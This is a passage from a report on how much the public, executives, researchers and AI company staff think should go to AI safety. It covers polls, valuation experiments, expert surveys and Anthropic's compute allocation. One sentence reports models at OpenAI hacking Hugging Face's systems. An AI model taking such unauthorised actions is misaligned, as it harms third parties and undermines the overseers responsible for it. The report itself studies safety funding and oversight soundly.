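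An executive who thinks mainly of false information may reasonably conclude that a modest budget for checking outputs is enough. The technology head at the medical-device company had an even more ordinary problem in mind when he or she talked about securing design documents. A person who fears losing control of AI may want a much larger share spent on safety because nobody yet knows how to prevent that. Most of the companies in the survey could do little to prevent a loss of control, however much they spent.

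### What 5% comes to in dollars

In October 2025, Just Capital claimed that 5% of AI spending came to hundreds of billions of dollars. It gave no calculation, and the figure is too high. *New Research Says AI Hype Is Everywhere*, from the careers site Interview Query, puts worldwide investment in AI around that time at $1.5 trillion, including chips and data centres. Five per cent of that is $75 billion. Quartz reported that the big technology firms were committing "hundreds of billions" to data centres, chips and other infrastructure, so Just Capital may have mistaken the total for the 5% share.

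The sums are far smaller for a single deployer. Organisations in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) expected to spend an average of $207 million on AI over the next 12 months, and 5% of that is about $10 million. A few very large spenders probably raise that average. In EY's survey, 77% of organisations spent less than $10 million on AI, so 5% would be under $500,000 for them. Such a company could exceed 5% by hiring one or two people.

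### Displaced workers and profits

Just Capital also asked what share of a company's AI investment should go toward supporting workers displaced by AI, for example through retraining or severance pay. The answers show whether the gap is specific to safety.

| Choosing more than 5% | Public | Investors | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, January 2026 | 59% | 49% | 30% |
| Displaced workers, January 2026 | 59% | 36% | 7% |
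| Safety, April 2026 | 59% | 56% | at most 46% |
| Displaced workers, April 2026 | 58% | 43% | 17% |

Executives are fairly willing to pay for safety compared with other social spending. In January, the gap between the public and executives was 29 points for safety and 52 points for displaced workers. About a quarter of executives thought companies should spend nothing on displaced workers, while almost none thought they should spend nothing on safety.

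The public gave almost identical answers to the two questions (25% chose up to 5% for safety, and 26% did for displaced workers), while investors and executives clearly distinguished between them. The public may think that both deserve the same share, but the answers would also match if many people were choosing "a lot" for any good cause or taking their cue from the answer bands. That possibility is a reason not to read the 59% as a considered view about safety budgets.

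The share of executives who support spending more than 5% on displaced workers rose from 7% in January to 17% in April, one of the few changes in executives' answers that chance would not easily explain. Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* (2026) gives the fall 2025 figure as 9%, though the full report also gives it as 8%. Over the same months, the share of executives who reported significant job cuts at their own organisation rose from 9% to 19%. Just Capital thinks most companies have not built support programmes because they have not yet laid off many people. Companies may similarly wait for an accident before they set up a safety budget.

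What a spending category includes matters a great deal in questions like these. Chief executives told BCG, a consulting firm, that they spent between 24% and 60% of their AI budgets on training and retraining their current workforce, depending on how committed they were to AI. A company could therefore spend a quarter of its AI budget on training and nothing on displaced workers. In April, 68% of the executives in Just Capital's survey said that their companies provided AI training, but only 27% said that they gave advance notice of layoffs, a step that 64% of the public called critical. Companies have their own reasons to pay for training, because it makes the remaining staff more productive. They probably also have their own reasons to pay for safety work that protects their data or reputation.

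The questions about profits are the only ones that set safety against other uses of money. In January, respondents chose their top three from seven uses for companies' profits from AI, including reinvesting in "data safety & security". Data safety was not in either group's top two, which were reinvesting in the workforce (61%) and lowering prices (55%) for the public, and research and development and returns to shareholders for executives. The option is narrower than AI safety, and spending profits is different from dividing up a budget, but the result suggests that the public's enthusiasm for a large safety share might weaken if the money would otherwise go towards wages or lower prices.

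In April, similar shares of investors (67%) and the public (63%) put the workforce in their top three. Lower prices were in the top three for 46% of investors, which was closer to the figure for executives (40%) than for the public (57%). In the first wave, respondents gave percentages of profit instead of a top three. Executives gave about 30% to research, 28% to shareholders, and either 15% (in the report) or 17% (in the press release) to worker training.

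Lower concern does not seem to explain why executives favour a smaller safety share. In January, 52% of executives were highly concerned about AI safety and security, compared with 47% of the public. Executives were also more likely to want AI to face more regulatory oversight than social media has had, by 78% to 59%. Similar shares of executives (74%) and the public (77%) agreed that companies should pay the full cost of powering new AI infrastructure, which falls mainly on data centre operators. But only 53% of executives, compared with 78% of the public, agreed that companies should pay local taxes without special breaks, which would cost many of the executives' own companies money.

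## Experiments with trade-offs and prices

When people have to choose between making AI safer and promoting innovation, a majority choose safety, but the majority is smaller in experiments than in opinion polls. No prominent experiment seems to have measured how much money people would give up to make AI safer. The closest results put a price on privacy in AI assistants. In an online game about a technology race, played for small amounts of real money, people chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

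### Asking people whether they would pay a given amount

Contingent valuation is a survey method for things that no shop sells, such as cleaner air. A study of AI safety could work like this:

1. Researchers describe a programme, such as a public agency that inspects advanced AI systems, and say how much it would reduce a particular risk.
2. They explain how people would pay for it, for example through an annual tax.
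3. They ask each respondent whether they would vote for the programme at one price, and vary the price at random between respondents.
4. They work out how quickly support falls as the price rises.

Suppose 70% of people would accept a tax of $10 a year, 50% would accept $50 and 20% would accept $200. The median willingness to pay is $50, which is the highest tax that could win a vote. The average is at least $57, because 20% of people would pay at least $10, another 30% at least $50 and another 20% at least $200. The average could be much higher if a few people would pay thousands, so estimates of it depend heavily on the highest price in the survey.

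Most people find it easier to accept or refuse a price than to think of one. The yes-or-no format also avoids the answer bands that make Just Capital's results hard to interpret, though respondents may treat the price shown as a hint about what is reasonable.

No prominent contingent valuation study seems to have covered the risks of advanced AI. The large sums that economists mention come from other sources, such as the value that US policymakers place on a life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* uses that value to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person.

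### Conjoint experiments with a price

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two packages whose features vary at random, such as a chatbot's price and whether an independent body has tested it for safety. Each respondent usually makes several of these choices. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate a feature's effect by comparing how often people choose packages with and without it.

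If one of the features is a cost, the results also give a willingness to pay:

willingness to pay = −(effect of the safety feature ÷ effect of one unit of cost)

The minus sign makes the answer positive, since people are normally less likely to choose a package that costs more. In a hypothetical example, independent safety testing makes people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a chatbot subscription, and each extra dollar a month makes them 2 points less likely to choose it. Willingness to pay for the testing is −(12 ÷ −2), or $6 a month.

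This calculation depends as much on how respondents react to the price as on how they react to the safety feature. Respondents may give the price less weight because they won't really have to pay it. If each dollar then lowers their chance of choosing the subscription by only 1 percentage point, the same formula gives $12, even though their interest in safety hasn't changed.

Researchers can also measure how much delay, rather than money, people would accept in exchange for safety. If safety testing raised support for a policy by 12 points and each year's delay in new AI products lowered it by 3, people would accept a delay of up to four years. Poll questions about whether safety is worth a slowdown leave out how long a slowdown people would accept, which an experiment like this could estimate.

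In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) used the formula to estimate how much users value data protection. In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in their monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Users placed the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations. The amounts were higher for more sensitive tasks.

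That is a lot for one feature, given what the same people pay now. Only 25% of the ChatGPT users in the survey paid for their own plan, and 68% had no paid plan. The method may also have raised the estimate. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, left out cases where people chose neither plan. Some of those people may have found both plans too expensive, and leaving them out would make users look less sensitive to price than they are.

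Even an accurate price for privacy would be little help in estimating what people would pay for AI safety. Users who pay for privacy get the benefit themselves, but most of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would go to other people.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

The largest recent conjoint experiment on AI safety is about regulation and includes no price. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They recruited at least 2,000 people per country from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

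Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three for AI in the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare. The proposals had three features:

- the aim, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI;
- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms;
- the level at which the rules would apply, either national or international.

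Proposals aimed at safety were 12.5 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. The other two features mattered much less. Government rules had a 2.9-point advantage over rules from technology firms, and international rules had the same advantage over national ones.

The 12.5 points understate how often people chose safety when they had the choice. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so respondents could not choose between safety and innovation. In the other pairs, they chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The last column of the table shows each country's result with the same adjustment.

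| Country | Effect of a safety aim, in percentage points | Approximate share choosing safety when the aims differed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% |
| India | 3.0 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 | 51% |
| All seven | 12.5 | 61% |

In India and China, the preference for safety was small enough to be due to chance. It became statistically significant in both countries when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the survey weights, which correct for groups that are hard to reach online. The weights matter most in India, where the panel included few people with little education and some respondents counted 17 times as much as the average respondent.

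Preferences differed much less between uses of AI than between countries. The effect of a safety aim was 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly.

The American figure of 65% is lower than the 80% who chose safety rules in Gallup's poll and the 73% who chose safe development in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. One reason may be that the experiment gave respondents other things to consider, so some may have accepted an innovation proposal because they liked who would write the rules. Respondents also read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in each area before choosing. Inattention probably explains little of the difference, because excluding the 39% of all respondents who failed a demanding attention check made the preference for safety only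 slightly stronger.

Many people in the study don't seem to have felt strongly. Respondents chose the first proposal listed 56% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as aiming at safety did. This order effect doesn't bias the results, because safety proposals came first and second equally often. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and aiming at safety raised the rating by only about 0.2 points. Even innovation proposals scored above the midpoint on average, which fits polls in which people wanted both safety and a national lead.

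Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The effect of a safety aim was 8.5 points smaller in the first group. This resembles the gap between executives and the public in Just Capital's surveys, but differences between countries may explain some of it. High incomes were most common in the Indian and Chinese samples (48% and 35%, compared with about 13% in the UK and US). People in India and China also cared least about putting safety first.

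The experiment can't show what people would pay for safety because none of its features was a price, a tax or a delay. Researchers could easily add a price by giving each proposal an annual cost per household, and then apply the formula above.

### Dividing a budget

Budget questions ask people to divide a fixed sum. A researcher might ask respondents to split $100 of an AI company's money between making models more capable, making them safer, lowering prices and paying shareholders. Every dollar for safety leaves one less for the other uses. The researcher then averages the amounts for each use.

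Asking people to divide $100 among spending options would improve on asking whether companies should spend more than 5% on safety, because it yields an average and shows people the alternatives. But the list of options affects the answers. People who have no firm view tend to spread money evenly, so they would give safety about $25 if it were one of four options. If the researcher split safety into "preventing misuse" and "keeping AI under human control", making five options, these people would give safety about $40. Varying the list at random would show how large this effect is.

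No prominent study seems to have asked the public to divide an AI budget between safety and other work. Just Capital came closest when it asked how companies should divide their profits from AI, rather than their development budgets.

### Donations and purchases with real money

Experiments can also use real money. In a donation experiment, researchers give each participant a bonus, say $10, and let them keep it or give some of it to an organisation that works on AI safety. The researchers then carry out the choices, or a random selection of them if the budget is small. A participant who gives $4 takes home $4 less, so the choice is a revealed preference.

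The amount participants donate depends on more than their concern about AI. Some will doubt that the organisation can achieve anything, and others will give generously because the bonus feels like a windfall. Offering some participants a different charity, such as one that works on pandemics, would help separate concern about AI from general generosity. No prominent study of public preferences seems to have measured donations to AI safety in this way.

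Researchers can use bids to study preferences about products that people can buy. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least what it cost to provide could use it and paid only that cost, while the others paid nothing and did not get access. If the cost was $4, someone who had bid $6 would pay $4.

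Bidding honestly is the best strategy because the bid determines whether a person buys, but not the price they pay. Bidding less than the subscription is worth to them risks missing a good purchase, and bidding more risks overpaying. Researchers could use the same procedure for two versions of an assistant, one with independent safety testing and one without, and take the difference between the bids as the value of the testing. This would measure what users would pay for their own safety, but miss most of what they would pay to protect society.

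### Why stated amounts can mislead

The best-known problem with these surveys is hypothetical bias, the tendency to overstate willingness to pay when no money changes hands. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared stated and real payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, and a few ratios were far higher. Dividing the $11.20 for privacy by 1.35 gives about $8.30. The true correction for AI could be quite different, because people have little experience paying for AI safety features.

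Researchers can reduce the bias by warning respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, by asking how certain they are and counting only the confident answers, or by explaining that the results may influence a real decision. Requiring real payments is the most reliable remedy, but it isn't possible here because protection from an AI catastrophe can't be sold to households individually.

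The bias may distort the amounts more than how people rank their priorities. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto found that Swiss answers to a conjoint survey about which immigrants should become citizens closely matched the results of real local votes on that question. Voting cost the Swiss no money, so the match is better evidence about whether people would vote for AI safety than about whether they would pay for it.

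People's answers may also hardly change with how much good their money would do. In an experiment from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Many people seem to have named a sum that felt right for a good cause, and some of Just Capital's respondents may have done the same.

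If people say they would pay the same amount for a small reduction in AI risk as for a large one, the results could be almost useless for setting a budget, because researchers can't tell how much safety the public wants to buy. Someone who would pay $50 to lower the risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 should pay roughly $500 to lower it by 10 in 1,000, unless they can't afford $500. The standard check is to ask random groups about different sizes of risk reduction and see whether the amounts rise with the size.

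Part of the trouble is that small probabilities are hard to picture. Surveys about health risks often use a grid of 1,000 squares with a few coloured in, or compare the risk with a familiar one such as dying in a car crash. These aids help less with AI because experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Respondents may ignore the survey's probability and use their own, so researchers should ask what probability they had in mind. The same difficulty would affect a survey that asked what chance of catastrophe people would tolerate in return for AI's benefits, which no prominent study seems to have measured either.

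People may judge how much to pay more accurately when a payment removes a risk entirely. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. Their average bid was close to the optimal amount under economic theory, although those who used the personalised service tended to bid too much. No company or government can offer a similar guarantee against an AI catastrophe.

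Free-riding can make donations understate what people would pay together, while hypothetical questions tend to overstate it. A person who gives $50 towards preventing a catastrophe gets no more protection than a neighbour who gives nothing, so both may keep their money even if each would gladly pay $50 to have the risk reduced. Contingent valuation studies often address free-riding by asking people to vote on a tax that everyone would pay if a majority agreed.

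Some people may also answer zero because they think AI companies should pay. A follow-up question asking why would distinguish them from people who don't value safety.

### A race game played for money

In experiments with prices, people act as customers or taxpayers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants act as developers. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They paired participants as rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

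In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and earned slightly more money. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.

The winner could lose all their earnings from the game, and the risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe. Losers did not face this risk. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 60% chance of losing their earnings, and one who had chosen it half the time had a 30% chance.

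| Maximum risk | Expected points if both always choose Safe | Expected points if both always choose Unsafe | Expected points for always choosing Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

At the two higher levels of risk, two players who always chose Safe would expect to earn far more than two who always chose Unsafe. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would lose the race and earn almost nothing. Against such a rival, always choosing Unsafe was slightly better, even at a maximum risk of 90%.

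Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players did not. Players' general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices in the game either. The researchers later added a group with a 10% risk, and its players chose Unsafe more often, so the size of the risk made some difference.

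Players responded most clearly to their rivals' choices. In one model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. Race position had a statistically significant effect in only one of the four models that included it, where it applied to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. Both patterns come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, and neither proves cause and effect.

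The game measures revealed preferences, but the players were online volunteers, 44% of them from South Africa, and they played for a couple of pounds. Every player had a rival, so the results can't show how much more safely people would have played without one. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

The game differs most from real AI development in who bears the risk. Unsafe choices in the game endangered only the player's own earnings, whereas an AI accident could harm millions of people outside the company. Researchers could test whether players take even more risks when bystanders bear part of the loss.

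## What researchers and AI company staff say

About seven in ten AI researchers want society to prioritize AI safety research more than it does now. They agree much less about how fast AI should advance. Few of the researchers who answer such surveys seem to work for frontier developers, and hardly any decide what those companies spend.

### Support for safety research since 2016

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In the latest survey, from December 2024, 72% wanted more or much more AI safety research, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

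Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results of the three earlier surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019 and published its findings on safety in 2021.

| Asked in | Run by | Responses | Response rate | Want safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 | about 20% | 68% |
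| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 17% | 68% |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 72% |

Almost all of the increase came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When AI Impacts ran its survey that summer, support had already reached 68% (69% according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). Only 167 people answered the safety question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise is too large to put down to chance, while the small rises since then could be.

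Support for safety research rose only slightly as researchers' fears grew. Between 2023 and 2024, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled from 5% to 10%, while the share who wanted more safety research rose by two percentage points. One reason may be that researchers who already wanted "more" could only move to "much more", and the 72% counts both answers.

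### What the researchers meant by safety

AI Impacts defines safety research as work aimed primarily at reducing risks from AI rather than improving what AI can do. This excludes risk reduction that comes from making systems more capable. The definition is close to the "mainly" test for safety spending and narrower than Just Capital's "safety and security".

The survey gave four examples of safety research:

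- making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety;
- research on long-term existential risks;
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification;
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI.

In 2023, AI Impacts showed half the respondents a fifth example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint of the same paper that this made no significant difference to the answers. Either researchers already thought of bias as a safety problem, or they answered based on their general attitude to the word "safety" and paid little attention to the list. Zhang and colleagues used their own definition of safety, so their 68% is not strictly comparable with the AI Impacts figures.

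The question also doesn't specify who should pay. Respondents said how much "society" should prioritise safety research compared with now, so they could have been thinking of government grants, company budgets or what doctoral students choose to study. It doesn't specify an amount either, so someone who thinks safety gets 1% of research money and should get 2% gives the same answer as someone who wants half. Like Just Capital's question about company budgets, it doesn't mention what would get less.

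Another part of the 2023 survey asked respondents to compare a safety problem with other problems in AI. They read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Russell's argument covers only one part of AI safety, so these answers don't contradict the 70%. They suggest, however, that support might be lower if researchers had to name the work that safety should replace.

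### Disagreement about speed

In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said a slower pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said a faster pace, and 29% said the current pace. A year earlier, 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. Some researchers must want both more safety research and faster progress, because the shares who want each, 72% and 34%, add up to more than 100%.

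Most of the American public, by contrast, thinks AI is developing too quickly. Researchers' opinions may have shifted since 2024. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, published by the Romanian site Playtech. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, in what appears to be the same survey. Even if the 103 researchers were a random sample, the margin of error would be 9 or 10 points. Cybernews also asked about the most advanced systems, whereas AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general.

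Researchers who want more safety work may have different dangers in mind than the public does. In 2024, 83% of researchers surveyed thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same about a powerful AI system with badly set goals. In 2023, 55% of those surveyed thought that people's worries about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher who holds that view could support a bigger safety budget and still object to spending it on the risks most voters fear.

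Opinions within the field also vary with people's jobs and what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 people, compared safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. Learning the concepts may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. The survey counted anyone with a year of professional work in machine learning as an expert.

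### Experts compared with the public

In a Pew Research Center comparison published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts and 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Yet the two groups were almost equally likely to worry that government regulation of AI would not go far enough (56% of experts and 58% of the public). Like daily AI users in the polls, many of these experts were optimistic about AI but also wanted limits on it.

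Among the experts Pew surveyed, about 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may know more about their employers' precautions, or they may be more inclined to think well of their employers. Either way, university researchers' answers are a poor guide to what company staff think.

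Anthropic has since compared its own staff with US adults in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Experts outside the companies fall in between. Portfolio cites a panel study in which the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts, while the median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

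These results are about what AI will do and whether it will be good for people. Pew didn't ask how much anyone should spend on safety, and the Anthropic comparison of expectations can't be converted into a spending figure. A person who expects very powerful AI by 2030 might want a large safety budget because the danger is near, or might want the company to get there before a less careful rival does.

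*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, reports how 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. If responsibility includes paying, these experts want companies and governments to pay, as many members of the public seem to.

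### A letter and a proposal

Some researchers and employees have signed public statements. Unlike surveys, which include people regardless of their views, these statements record only those who agreed to sign a text, usually written by someone else.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. The number of signatures shows that concern inside the companies extends well beyond the best-known members of their safety teams. It doesn't show what share of staff agree, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or worried about their careers. The letter was also about pace, which a company could change without changing its spending on safety, and vice versa.

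The best-known proposal about money is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets towards safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as economists, lawyers and social scientists. The paper estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

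A third is far above the 5% line in Just Capital's surveys, and more than five times the 6% of research compute that Anthropic classed as safety work in July 2026. The comparison is loose, because the proposal covers entire research budgets and includes ethical use as well as safety. The figure isn't derived from an estimate of how much risk the money would remove. The proposal describes it as comparable to spending on capabilities, so it's best read as a judgement that safety should be a main purpose of AI research. It isn't known how many other researchers share that judgement. The 72% who want "more" would include anyone who favours a third and anyone who would settle for a small increase.

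### National security professionals

Government officials who deal with AI also have some expertise but no control over companies' budgets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives their number as 111. The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run it.

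The survey asked respondents how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people, and how high that probability could be before they would no longer push to keep the US ahead in AI. 61% gave an estimate at or above their own limit. This question is more exact than polls that ask the public to choose between safety and the national lead, because those polls don't specify a level of risk.

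Many respondents must have had low limits. Only 40% put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more. If both questions covered the same period, at least 21% of respondents thought the chance was below 5% but at or above the most they would accept.

The 61% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is still a majority at the low end, but only if these 111 people are typical of their profession. The published results don't include views on how much companies or the government should spend on safety. The closest result is that 93% of the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions wanted mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI. Such rules would push companies to spend something, but the amount would depend on what the rules required.

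### Who answers the surveys

Researchers who worry about AI might be more willing to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by writing to every author it can find and describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. In 2023 it also offered $50 for taking part, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate. According to its *FAQ*, respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as everyone else.

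That check concerned extinction risk, but a similar calculation works for safety research. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, support among the remaining respondents would still be about 67%. An excess of safety enthusiasts therefore can't explain the result.

Researchers who don't respond to surveys are harder to account for. In 2024, about 90% of those invited did not reply, and their opinions could differ from respondents' for reasons unrelated to enthusiasm for safety. AI Impacts found in 2023 that women were about a third less likely than average to respond and that people who had studied in Asia were about a sixth less likely. Another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers had an even lower response rate, at 4%. Only 3% of its respondents named existential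 risk as their main concern in an open-ended question, although others may still take it seriously.

The survey's most important gap is in its coverage of staff at frontier developers. AI Impacts finds people to survey through their publications, and these companies now publish less at the conferences and journals it uses, so its researchers think the 2024 sample probably underrepresents frontier company staff. The survey may describe AI research as a whole quite well but provide little information about the few thousand people who train the most capable models.

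### From a researcher's view to a company's budget

Even a perfect survey of researchers and AI company staff would be weak evidence about what developers spend on safety, because executives and boards decide how to divide the money and compute. An engineer who thinks a third of the budget should go to safety may work full time on making models more capable, because that is the job they were hired to do.

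Employees have some influence because AI companies compete hard for skilled researchers. They can ask to join a safety team, press managers for more compute, or resign. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Giving up a job at such a company is a large sacrifice, so a resignation reveals more about a person's priorities than a survey answer or a signature. Its effect on the company is uncertain. If the people who care most about safety leave, those who remain may ask for less of it.

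As with Just Capital's executives, it would help to ask employees at each frontier developer what share of research compute and staff goes to safety and what share should. Comparing their estimates of the current share with the company's records would also show how much they know about its budget.

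## What developers allocate to safety

The most direct evidence of what a frontier developer allocates to safety comes from Anthropic, which put about 6% of its compute for AI research into safety work in one week of July 2026. If that week was typical, safety took roughly 4% of the company's total compute spending, or about 2% of its revenue. Outsiders have also counted safety staff and publications at several developers, and a panel of experts has graded the companies' safety practices, but these measures are much rougher. None of them uses the same total as Just Capital's question to the public about AI investment.

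### Compute

Anthropic's sample week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to Infobae. The company measures compute partly because outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A data centre can record which jobs run on which chips and for how long, but nobody can log how much of an engineer's attention goes to safety.

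A single week is a small sample because a developer's use of compute is uneven. A large training run can occupy many chips for weeks and then end. If a company uses 6% of its research compute for safety and then pauses half of its other research, the safety share rises to 11% without any extra safety work. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

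More weeks of data would help, and Soni reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly. The 6% figure depends for now on Anthropic's classification of its own work, but the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data, which would let them monitor figures like these.

The safety share was higher, at 12%, for research carried out by AI agents. If that research is part of the total, it can't have used more than half of the research compute, because 12% of half is already 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, the safety share of the remaining three-quarters was 4%:

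0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%

So the research that people led must have had a safety share below 6%. One likely reason is that people still direct the largest training runs, which use far more compute than most safety experiments. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from 1% in March. The overall safety share could therefore rise as agents take on more of the work, but only if they continue to devote the same share of their compute to safety once they also direct the largest training runs.

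Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each developer publish a fuller disclosure every two weeks, covering all of its compute. The company would log every job on its chips, convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs into categories. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as non-capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would check the results.

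Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with invented figures. In one fortnight, their imaginary company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 4% for classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse, and 21% for serving customers. The remaining 7% is idle. If all of the "other research" is safety work, safety takes 6% of research compute but 4% of all compute, or 8% of all compute if the classifiers are included.

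Auditing also has limits. Dean and Larsen think that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to verify a large cut in capabilities research. But if the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, the error could be as large as the entire share that goes to safety.

### Money

Anthropic's prospectus, which it filed in October 2026 in order to sell shares to the public, gives no figure for safety spending. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the document closely, thinks it plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that the company sounds as normal as possible to investors. The financial figures in it, or in press reports of the draft, include:

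- about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026;
- $141.1 billion raised from investors, with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June;
- $7.3 billion spent on compute in 2025, against revenue of $4.6 billion, and more than that spent on compute in the first half of 2026 alone;
- around $450 billion of cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel;
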